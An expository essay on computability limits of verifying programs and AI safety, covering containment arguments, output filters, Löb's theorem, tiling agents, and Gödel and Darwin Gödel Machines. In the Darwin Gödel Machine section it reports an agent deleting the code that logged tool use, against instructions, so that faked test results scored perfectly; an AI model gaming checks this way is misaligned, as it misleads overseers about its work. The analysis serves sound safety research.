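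Their example for Peano arithmetic is a theorem by Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington, a modest extension of Ramsey's theorem. Ramsey's theorem implies that if we connect every two of six points with a red or blue line, some three of them are connected by lines of one colour. More generally, for any number of colours and any group size, a large enough collection of points always contains a group of that size whose lines all have the same colour. The theorem also holds if we colour triples or larger sets of points instead of pairs. Paris and Harrington numbered the points and also required the group to have at least as many members as the lowest number in it.

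The Paris–Harrington theorem gives a natural search program that halts on every input, although Peano arithmetic can't prove that it does. The program takes a number of colours, a set size and a minimum group size, and tries N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It stops at the first N for which every colouring of the sets of the given size drawn from 1 to N leaves some group of those numbers with all its sets the same colour. The group must have at least the minimum size and at least as many members as the value of its smallest number. Each N can be checked in finitely many steps because there are finitely many colourings. The program doesn't search for proofs, so self-reference isn't the only source of programs whose good behaviour is unprovable in a given theory. ZFC proves that this program always halts, and people who verify software can use theories stronger than Peano arithmetic.

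Sachse-Åkerlind is less willing to assume that ordinary programs are safe, because we often know a function only through a program that computes it. Before using a faster program instead, we have to prove that it computes the same function. With H, replacing the program was easy because we knew that the task was to accept everything. Sachse-Åkerlind shows that in other cases a replacement may exist even though T can't prove that it does.

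Take any program p and any computable time limit r. Sachse-Åkerlind constructs a program p′ that computes the same function as p. On input x, p′ does the following:

1. Search briefly through the theorems of T for the statement "some program computes the same function as p′ and keeps to the limit r on infinitely many inputs".
2. If the search doesn't find it, run p on x.
3. If it does, run each program numbered up to x for as long as r allows, and return a number larger than all the results obtained in that time.

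Suppose T proves the statement. Since T is sound, there is a program k that computes the same function as p′ and keeps to the limit infinitely often. On some large x, p′ finds the theorem and runs programs including k, which finishes in time. But p′ then returns a larger number than k does, so the two don't compute the same function. This contradiction shows that T doesn't prove the statement, and p′ always runs p. If p keeps to the limit r, then p is a fast program for the function. But someone who defines the function by p′ can't prove in T that any fast program for it exists.

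Sachse-Åkerlind calls such defining programs anomalous, and shows that we can't avoid them by considering only programs that provably halt or only efficient ones. If T proves that p and the program that calculates r always halt, then T also proves that p′ always halts. The extra memory that p′ needs for its search can be as little as the logarithm of x. Sachse-Åkerlind suggests that we may have failed to prove P = NP because we defined some problem by an anomalous program, although few researchers believe that P = NP.

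The thesis concludes that there is no way to know whether a given defining program is anomalous, and that it is "only a hope" that natural ones are not. This is too strong, because if T proves that a program keeps to a time limit, the program isn't anomalous with respect to that limit. But when we have no proof, the claim is right about what T can prove. If T proved that it could not prove some particular statement, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. T therefore never proves of any program that a search for a proof in T is hopeless. We know that H is such a program because we constructed it that way and assumed that T is consistent.

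Hutter may still be right that using only programs with proofs is a mild restriction in practice. The known examples give no reason to think that the correctness of ordinary software is unprovable in ZFC, but they don't rule it out. For the Goldbach version of insertion sort, nobody knows whether a proof of correctness is merely hard to find or does not exist. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Peano arithmetic can prove this by checking every pair of smaller primes. So if Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture, the conjecture is true and the program sorts every list.

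## The dispute over whether AI safety can be verified at all

In 2021 the halting problem became part of a public argument about AI. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that if an AI system were far more intelligent than any human, no algorithm could reliably stop it from harming people. Many press reports took this to mean that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

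### The argument about containment

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two tasks. A function Harm(R, D) decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A function Control(R, D) then blocks the run if it will and allows it if it won't. Their proof that Harm can't exist uses a program like this, where T is any Turing machine and I is any input to it:

```
haltharm(T, I):
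    run T on I
    harm_humans()
```

Running T on I is a harmless calculation, so `haltharm` does harm exactly when T halts on I. If Harm were always right, we could use it to solve the halting problem. We used the same construction earlier to show that no algorithm can decide which programs sort.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied the following month. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) presents the same short program and objects that designers study the particular program they are building and don't have to judge arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable,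 says that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this objection by assuming that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine on every input, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They argue that formal verification only works for restricted classes of programs, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't belong to such a class because its input is the state of the world.

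This has some merit. `haltharm` is a particular program, two lines long, and no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. So having a specific program to examine isn't always enough to determine whether it will do harm.

But the premise doesn't support the conclusion. A program could simulate any Turing machine it receives, throw away the result and do nothing else. Its language may well include a harmful operation, but the program never uses that operation, so it never harms anyone. We can't predict when `haltharm` does harm because of its second line, which somebody wrote.

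CSER answers the premise by saying that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out. This is a significant restriction, since AI agents often write and run their own code. A less drastic option is to let the agent run any code but limit what the code can affect, as in the simulation example. CSER also concedes that a system can be predictable in principle and still be so complicated that it has unforeseen consequences.

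The theorem also sets a strict standard for the controller, which must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks every run it can't prove harmless is sound, and the halting problem doesn't rule it out. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, we have to accept a small but positive error rate. They don't mention that all the errors could be harmless runs that the controller blocks. Those errors would make the controller less useful, perhaps much less.

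To show how hard such questions are in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues point to Turing machines with only five states. About 40 of these seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them, with a proof checked in Coq. The question of which machines run forever is now settled for all five-state machines, even though no algorithm can settle it for machines of every size.

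### Building systems from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can check every AI model. They conclude that designers should build models with a guarantee from the start instead of verifying an arbitrary model afterwards. The journal version was published in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

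They assume somebody has written a judge function J(i, o), which takes a model's input i and output o and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if J returns true for its output on every input. Whether J captures what people want is a separate problem, which AI researchers call outer alignment.

Melo and colleagues adapt the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to show that no verifier can decide alignment for every model. Their proof uses a model that runs the verifier on its own text and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. This model must contain the verifier and have time to run it, so the argument doesn't show that the verifier would fail on models that are too small to contain it or finish too quickly to run it.

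Melo and colleagues then describe an infinite family of provably aligned models. The family contains every model you can build from a finite set of models proved to be aligned, using a finite set of operations proved to preserve alignment.

For example, suppose a model outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and J approves any number from 0 to 1. We can make any such model aligned by replacing outputs below 0 with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1. If we average or multiply the outputs of two aligned models, the result is still between 0 and 1. One proof therefore covers every combination we build this way, however many models it includes. We can't add outputs, because 0.7 + 0.7 is more than 1.

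Many properties that matter for safety may be more like addition. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that combining aligned systems doesn't generally preserve alignment, because systems that are each aligned can be harmful collectively.

### Checking every input, or filtering every output

For a model that always halts, Melo and colleagues describe two ways to get a guarantee without building the model from proved parts. The first is to run the model on every input and apply J to each result, which takes 2ᴸ runs if inputs are L bits long.

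Checking every possible input is infeasible even for small images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, takes 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits, so there are 2^6272 possible images, or about 10^1888. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable number of steps. A computer making 10^18 checks per second would take two weeks to make 2^80 checks, enough to cover every possible image of ten pixels.

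A better method is to divide the inputs into regions on which the network is linear. The earlier proof about the small network that sorts two numbers used two such regions. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Deciding whether a system halts doesn't, in general, make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it does and credit halting with making alignment decidable in the title of the journal version. The programs from earlier that sort a list of length n unless some other program halts within n steps all halt on every input, but no algorithm can decide which of them sort every list, because lists can have any length. Checking every input works only because L is fixed.

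The second method is to filter the output:

```
filtered(i):
    o = model(i)
    if J(i, o) then return o
               else return default(i)
```

Here `default(i)` is an output that we already know J approves for input i. If J approves the model's output, the program returns it; otherwise the program returns `default(i)`, so J approves the result in both cases. The check adds only one call to J per input, so it is practical whenever J is fast.

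The proof assumes nothing about the model except that it halts, so it works even for one that outputs random bits. The filter is a wrapper, like the step counter, and leaves similar questions open. We have proved that J approves every output, but not that J is right or that the outputs are useful.

For sorting, neither is a problem. J can check the output against the sorting specification, and the default can be the output of insertion sort. For an AI system that controls a machine, the default might be "do nothing". If J rejects every other command, the filtered system is aligned but useless, because it never acts.

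Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining J. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, trained models that detect and block harmful outputs from language models. If we use a trained classifier as J, the proof still holds, but it guarantees only that the classifier approved the output. Großmann cites several results about how unreliable such judges can be. Ball and colleagues identified settings in which filtering a language model's outputs is computationally intractable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers designed to detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and found they did about as well as chance on attacks that manipulate the context.

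### Putting the model in a loop

A language model writes text one piece at a time and stops when it produces a special end marker. It isn't guaranteed to produce one, so the people who run these models set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop, in which the model selects an action, receives the result and selects again. This loop might run forever even though every pass through the model halts.

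Even a simple model can become unpredictable this way. A small network can carry out the table lookup in each step of a Turing machine. If a loop repeats that step and has unlimited storage, the system can run any program. We could check the network on every possible input and still have no general way to find out whether the loop ends. If it never ends, a J that judges only the final answer has nothing to judge.

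A filter J inside the loop can still guarantee that the agent never carries out a command J rejects, however long the loop runs, provided J checks each command first. But J can miss harm that results from many commands together. For example, J might approve the deletion of any single file, and the agent could then delete all of them. We could give J the whole history of the run, but a history can have any length, so we could no longer check every possible input.

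Melo and colleagues propose limiting the number of steps. A system that stops after N passes and reads L bits in each can receive at most 2^(NL) different sequences of inputs, so its alignment is decidable again, although there are many more cases than before. They say that this doesn't make the system aligned.

They also propose giving the system a utility function with a running-time penalty that eventually exceeds every possible reward. They claim that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system maximises that function, whereas a step counter works whatever objective the system pursues. Whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers specified is the problem that Melo and colleagues set out to address.

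### A claim about all finite systems

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite machines that halt doesn't solve the problem. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a graph. First-order sentences describe structures with phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object".

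The proof uses the halting problem again. For any program a, we can write a sentence describing a table that records a complete run of a. The first row is the starting position, each row follows from the one before, and some row shows that a has halted. A finite structure that fits this description exists exactly when a halts, so the negation of the sentence is true in every finite structure exactly when a never halts. An algorithm that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore solve the halting problem.

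Gumbau Mezquita treats finite structures as possible configurations of hardware and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He concedes that an exhaustive search can determine whether any one configuration is safe, though the search may take far too long to carry out.

Designers don't usually need a claim about all finite systems, because they build one system or a family of similar ones. Even when they need a claim about every size, they may be able to prove it, just as the proof that insertion sort works covers lists of every length. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every sentence, but, like Rice's theorem, it leaves open what we can prove about a particular one.

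Gumbau Mezquita demands the universal claim because an advanced AI system may modify itself. A guarantee would then have to hold for whatever the system becomes.

### Systems that change themselves

Gumbau Mezquita models self-modification as a rule Φ that takes a program's text and returns the text of its next version. What the next version computes must depend only on what the current one computes. He assumes that a program that never halts counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether Φ preserves its status as safe or unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether Φ preserves a program's status depends only on the function the program computes.

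He draws two conclusions from this theorem, neither of which follows. The first is that no algorithm can tell whether the next version of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. The second is that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a permanent certificate of safety.

In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, "safe" means halting on every input, and Φ turns every program into one that runs forever on all inputs except possibly 0. The next version is never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The theorem's question is undecidable here only because we can't always tell whether the current program is safe, which the first conclusion assumes we know.

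A different rule shows that the second conclusion is false. Let Φ turn a program p into one that computes p(0) and p(1), returns p(0) + 1 if they are equal, and runs forever if they aren't. This rule satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. For instance, it turns the program that returns its input unchanged, which is safe, into one that never halts. But if we start with the program that always returns 0, the next version always returns 1, the one after that always returns 2, and so on. The function the system computes changes with every version, and a one-line induction proves that every version halts on every input.

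A weaker claim is true, namely that for some rules no algorithm can predict whether a safe program will have a safe successor. Suppose the next version begins by running whatever program the current version prints on input 0. A current version that just prints a program's text and stops is safe, but its successor halts only if the printed program does. Predicting whether the successor halts in every case would solve the halting problem.

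Designers don't have to let a system change itself by such a rule. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if they allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though the system then has less scope to improve. They can also stop the system after each change and verify it again before it resumes, or require it to supply a proof before it acts. He accepts that designers can verify a general AI system "for one fixed structure at one instant". So the dispute is about whether a guarantee can last, which depends on the changes designers allow.

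He also argues that every practical verifier can be fooled, because it examines only finitely many inputs, and a system can behave well on those and badly on others. That is true of testing, but a verifier can also analyze a program's text. The induction for insertion sort, for example, covers infinitely many lists without running the program on any of them.

The same mistake affects his argument against using one AI system to supervise another. He claims that an adequate supervisor has to be as general as the system it supervises, and so needs a supervisor of its own. But a simple proof checker can confirm a proof about a program far more complicated than itself.

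### Being accurate and being trusted

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that a highly reliable AI verifier would fail to verify some programs that people can verify. They presented the result in 2026 at FORC, a conference on the foundations of responsible computing.

Their definitions are strict. An AI system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

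The proof uses a program G. Its inputs are a program P and a text r, which may be a record of A examining P:

```
G(P, r):
    if r is a valid record of A concluding "P always halts"
    then run P on (P, r) and return a different answer
    else return 0
```

If A is accurate, G always halts, because checking a record takes finitely many steps and G runs P only if A has concluded that P always halts.

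But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, there would be a record r of it doing so. Given G and r as inputs, G would run itself on those same inputs and return a different answer from the one it obtained. G always gives the same answer to the same inputs, so this is impossible unless the run never ends, in which case A was wrong. A therefore abstains, although anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G always halts.

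Accuracy is a property of A, while trust is people's assumption that A is accurate. If A is accurate but nobody trusts it, G still always halts and A abstains, but nobody has the proof. If people trust A but it isn't accurate, their proof starts from a false assumption, and G may run forever.

This comparison between people and machines is a bit unfair, because the people can assume that A is accurate and A can't. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could verify G too, although there would be another program that it couldn't verify. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do things no machine can. Critics replied that humans can't be certain their own reasoning is sound either.

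The result still holds when programs' running time is limited. For any number N, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that calls A to check whether the program itself halts within N steps. The program stops immediately if A answers "no", and otherwise runs forever. If A answered "no" quickly, the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. So A must abstain unless it spends almost N steps on the question, about as long as it would take to run the program and see. People who trust A can prove straight away that the program doesn't halt within N steps.

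Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar theorem about verifying that a program never enters certain harmful states. If a verifier is accurate, always halts and never enters those states itself, it can't certify every harmless program that people who trust it can prove harmless. The theorem doesn't show that relying on such a verifier is dangerous, because an accurate verifier never certifies a harmful program. Such a verifier might still handle nearly all the programs anyone writes, and Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case. They add, more speculatively, that programs that call the AI system judging them may become plausible as these systems become more general.

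### One agent in an open-ended world

CSER is right that designers only have to verify particular programs. But an agent that acts in the world will meet situations nobody listed in advance, so a proof that even one agent is safe has to cover an unlimited number of situations.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, model robots that repeat a cycle of reading sensors, computing for a limited time and acting. A robot has a property, such as obeying the traffic rules, only if every endless sequence of interactions it could produce satisfies the property. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if some robots have a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it has that property. One robot in their proof stands idle while it simulates a Turing machine, a few instructions per cycle, and starts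 to misbehave if the machine halts. Each cycle finishes on time, so the undecidability doesn't come from the robot getting stuck. They also prove that no verifier can settle the question by interacting with robots for a finite time.

These theorems are again about all robots. A proof about a particular robot may still be possible, even if the robot runs forever. For example, if the last step of every cycle reduces any speed command above 5 km/h to 5 km/h, the robot never commands a higher speed, whatever situations it meets.

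That proof is easy because the property concerns only the robot's own output. Whether the robot injures somebody also depends on how people, other vehicles and the ground respond. A proof that it won't has to assume something about them, usually in the form of a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings behave. If the assumption is false, the proof guarantees nothing. The insertion sort proof avoided this problem because the definition of a list covers every input the program could receive, but nobody has a comparable definition of every situation a robot could be in.

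Großmann accepts that designers can guarantee narrow objectives under restricted conditions, but argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. The computational results he cites don't prove this because, as he says himself, they concern the worst case. His examples of missing knowledge are more persuasive. In one, an AI system helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anybody knows. But a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction may already exist unnoticed or emerge later, and the same help could then be dangerous in a way that no analysis of the system's program would reveal.

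## Self-modifying programs that must prove each change is good

Designers can require a self-modifying program to prove that each change is an improvement before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes such a design. A Gödel machine has two parts that run side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can start out as any existing learning method. The proof searcher looks for a program to replace the current one. The replacement can change almost everything, including the proof searcher.

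The proofs are in a fixed theory T. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the designers' assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. Utility is typically the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's lifetime, where rewards are numbers the machine receives as input.

The searcher writes a candidate program, `switchprog`, and tries to prove a statement of this form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

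```
(expected utility if switchprog takes over at time t)
   > (expected utility if the current program continues at time t)
```

Time t is slightly in the future, because checking and switching take time. If the searcher finishes a proof early enough, the machine waits until t and then hands control to `switchprog`.

Unlike Hutter's algorithm M, a Gödel machine can speed up its own proof search, and it has to prove things only about its own future, not about every possible input. It starts with a version of Levin's universal search, which runs short programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording a fact about the machine's current memory, so they can't write an invalid proof.

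The target theorem compares switching now with everything the current program might do later, including switching to a better program that it hasn't found yet. If waiting for that program would be better, the target theorem is false. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that the machine would not have done better by waiting. He assumes that T is consistent, but his conclusion also requires the axioms about the environment to be true. In one of his examples, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine proves that it should set off right away and leaves the details of the route for later. If the shops actually close at 8, the proof is still valid, but the machine can't buy food.

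A Gödel machine may never adopt a better program, even if one exists. Suppose its solver does the same job as the machine H from earlier, but in 2n² steps instead of n². Switching to H would halve the time, but T can't prove that H is fast, so the Gödel machine keeps its solver.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine ignores such improvements, but he argues that theorems about infinitely many inputs are mostly irrelevant to a real machine, which has a limited life and meets a limited number of events. T has a proof about H for each input length, but finding it may amount to running H on every input of that length, which could take longer than the machine has. In practice, the machine misses an improvement whenever it can't find a proof in time.

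He also argues that if a rewrite can't be proved useful, "humans cannot do much either". But people can add an axiom to T, as we did to prove that H is fast, or try the rewrite and see what happens.

### Löb's theorem

A further difficulty affects even the simplest candidate, a copy of the current program. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that a program that acts only on proofs can't, in general, approve a successor that relies on the same axioms. This follows from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

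Let T be a theory that contains basic arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem says that if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true". Let T′ be T with "P is false" as an extra axiom.
2. T′ proves that T does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
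3. If T′ were inconsistent, then assuming that P is false would lead to a contradiction in T, and T would prove P. T′ can follow this reasoning, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory does that. So T′ is inconsistent, and T proves P.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system can prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove.

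Suppose that a program A performs an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. A could hand over control to B, which follows the same rule with the same theory but runs on a faster computer. To do so, A needs a proof in T that whatever B does is safe.

Suppose T proves that a dangerous action, such as wiping the disk, is unsafe. B will wipe the disk only if it finds a proof in T that doing so is safe. If B found such a proof, T would be inconsistent. To exclude this using only B's rule, A would have to prove that T is consistent, which it can't do in T.

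For actions in general, A must prove in T that an action is safe if T proves it safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it can prove safe. So A could approve B on these grounds only if T proved in advance that every action B might evaluate was safe, even though some are unsafe.

A can still approve successors whose behaviour is simple enough to analyse directly, such as the robot that caps its own speed at 5 km/h. But a more capable successor is usually built to do things its predecessor couldn't have worked out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in requiring that a theory of self-modification allow for this, and calls the requirement the Vingean principle.

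Schmidhuber responds to worries about later rewrites by saying that the machine makes a rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow. The target theorem requires this, but Löb's theorem limits how often T can prove it. A rewrite that makes the machine do the same things sooner may be easy to justify, because the machine relies on T's proofs whether or not it switches, so doubt about T may not affect the comparison. A rewrite that will lead to different actions, chosen on the basis of proofs nobody has seen yet, is harder to justify.

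### Ways round the obstacle

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves about safety is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A program that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T. The last program can't approve any successor of this kind. Designers could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and allow a million rewrites, but they would have to fix the number in advance, and each program could prove less than the one before.

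Another approach, called parametric polymorphism, adds to the theory an unspecified number κ, which represents how much trust is left. Each program proves only that its successor is safe if κ is large enough. One reader of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a forum post, suspected that the chain of successors must still end when some program finds that κ is too small. The reply was that no program ever gains any information about κ, so each can approve another like itself. However, no program in the chain can conclude that its successor is safe without assuming that κ is large enough.

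Programs can also trust their successors too much. Suppose a program has to press a button at some point, and it can prove that its successor will press it. Then it doesn't need to press the button itself. If every later program reasons the same way, no program ever presses the button.

Designers can also drop the requirement to prove that the successor's actions are safe. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a guide to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, suggests that A should only have to prove that B follows the same rule as A. That may be easy, since it is a fact about B's code. The designers then have to trust T themselves, because no program in the chain justifies it, but this seems a small drawback if they trust T anyway. The commenter also points out that the programs can never adopt a better theory.

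*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes that the original program keep control and use its successor only as a theorem-proving assistant, without letting it act. If the successor supplies complete proofs, the original program can check each one and doesn't need to trust the successor. For a self-modifying program, this could mean making part of the code off limits to changes, which gives up the Gödel machine's freedom to rewrite everything.

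Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* avoids infinite sets. Physics suggests that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, and a theory restricted to a fixed finite world can be both consistent and complete. But settling a question in such a theory may require checking every possible state of that world, which is infeasible even if the world is only one computer's memory.

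Other approaches change the rules for what an agent believes. Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about an agent: it believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it believes everything its logic proves, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can consider self-referential statements, and offers two logics that stay consistent. Any such logic has to weaken at least one of the three assumptions, so there is some ordinary inference that its agents can't always make.

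Demski and colleagues replace proof with expected utility, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that only assign probabilities. In their first result, an agent picks a complete policy, meaning an action for every possible observation. They assume utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how its code chooses those actions. For any policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

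They find this unsatisfying, since no realistic agent plans its whole life in one calculation. But an agent that decides one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. Pressing green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and anything else earns nothing. An agent that expects to press red the other time will press red this time too, and would have a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues have to assume that such cases don't arise, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Even then, their theorem only shows that the agent has no reason to modify itself, and its beliefs about the results of its actions could still be wrong.

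### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The other option is to test rewrites instead of proving that they are good. Schmidhuber's earlier practical systems did this by undoing self-modifications unless the machine went on to earn reward faster. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model read files, run commands and edit programs. The agents rewrite this code, while the language model stays fixed.

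The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores and fewer offspring are more likely to be chosen, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
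4. The system tests the new agent on a coding benchmark, starting with 10 tasks and continuing with more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of changes to existing Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing between them. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that only accepted higher scores would have discarded them.

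Some of the gain carried over to a different language model and to different benchmarks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the first agent with the same model. It also scored 28.9% on Polyglot. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

In a separate experiment, an agent gamed its score. The language model sometimes made up results for tests it hadn't run. To catch this, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's code record every real use of a tool with special markers, and the agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text. Agent number 114 reached the maximum score after only two modifications. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checker found nothing even though the model could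 still fake test results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checker from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when they didn't hide it.

Later systems change how the search works. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent and its descendants (its clade) are together. This criterion is closer to the Gödel machine's target theorem, which also counts the value of later rewrites. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that the Hyperagents system lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them and has produced gains in several domains.

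### What a proof and a score establish

A proof of the target theorem is about one particular replacement and covers every future that the axioms allow, including situations nobody has tested. A benchmark score is also about one particular program, but it only measures how well that program did on certain tasks. An agent that would solve half of all such tasks can easily score between 37% and 63% on a sample of 60. The rise from 20% to 50% is too large to be luck, but the scores often can't show whether a single modification helped.

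Choosing the highest scorer adds an upward bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got about 14% on both.

Zhang and colleagues say that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For instance, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how the language model responds to it, so a proof would need axioms describing that response. Without such axioms, a Gödel machine would have left the first agent unchanged.

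Requiring a proof wouldn't have prevented the gaming either. If the utility function is the checker's score, deleting the markers raises the utility, and a Gödel machine that could prove this would make the same change. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can't switch to a bogus utility function unless the switch is good according to the present one, but this doesn't help when the present one is already wrong.

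Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards don't depend on the scores. Zhang and colleagues run every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit. Like the step counter, the timer works no matter how an agent rewrites itself, as long as the agent can't edit the timer. They also suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

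## Neural networks that exist but that training does not find

Mathematicians have proved, for each of several desirable properties, that a network with that property exists, but training usually produces networks that lack it.

### Universal approximation

In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous function on a compact domain, which is a region of limited size that includes its own boundary, and choose how much error to allow. Some neural network then stays within that error of the function everywhere in the domain. The network needs only one layer of neurons between its inputs and its output, provided the layer is large enough. (A neuron computes one weighted sum and applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to it.)

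With a single input, such a network is easy to construct. For example, this one approximates x² for x between 0 and 1, using ten neurons:

```
0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9)
```

Each term is zero until x reaches a certain point, after which it makes the line steeper. The network equals x² at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and its error between these points is at most 0.0025.

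We could choose these weights because we had a formula for the function. We have no such formula for whether a picture shows a cat, only collections of labelled pictures. The theorem doesn't specify which weights would work, how many neurons the network needs or how to find it. We also can't repeat the construction above with more inputs. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, so a grid with ten values for each number would have 10^3072 points.

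### Interval bound propagation

The theorem also leaves open whether anyone can prove that the network behaves well. Image classifiers, for instance, often change their answer after an alteration too small for people to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. To rule them out around a given picture, we need to prove that the network gives the same label to every picture in a box around it. If the picture has 3,072 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and each may change by up to 2, the box can contain 5^3072 pictures, or about 10^2147.

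Interval bound propagation covers the whole box in one pass. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a guaranteed range for each result, layer by layer, using these rules:

- Addition: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- Subtraction: [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].
- Multiplication by a positive number k: k·[a, b] = [ka, kb].
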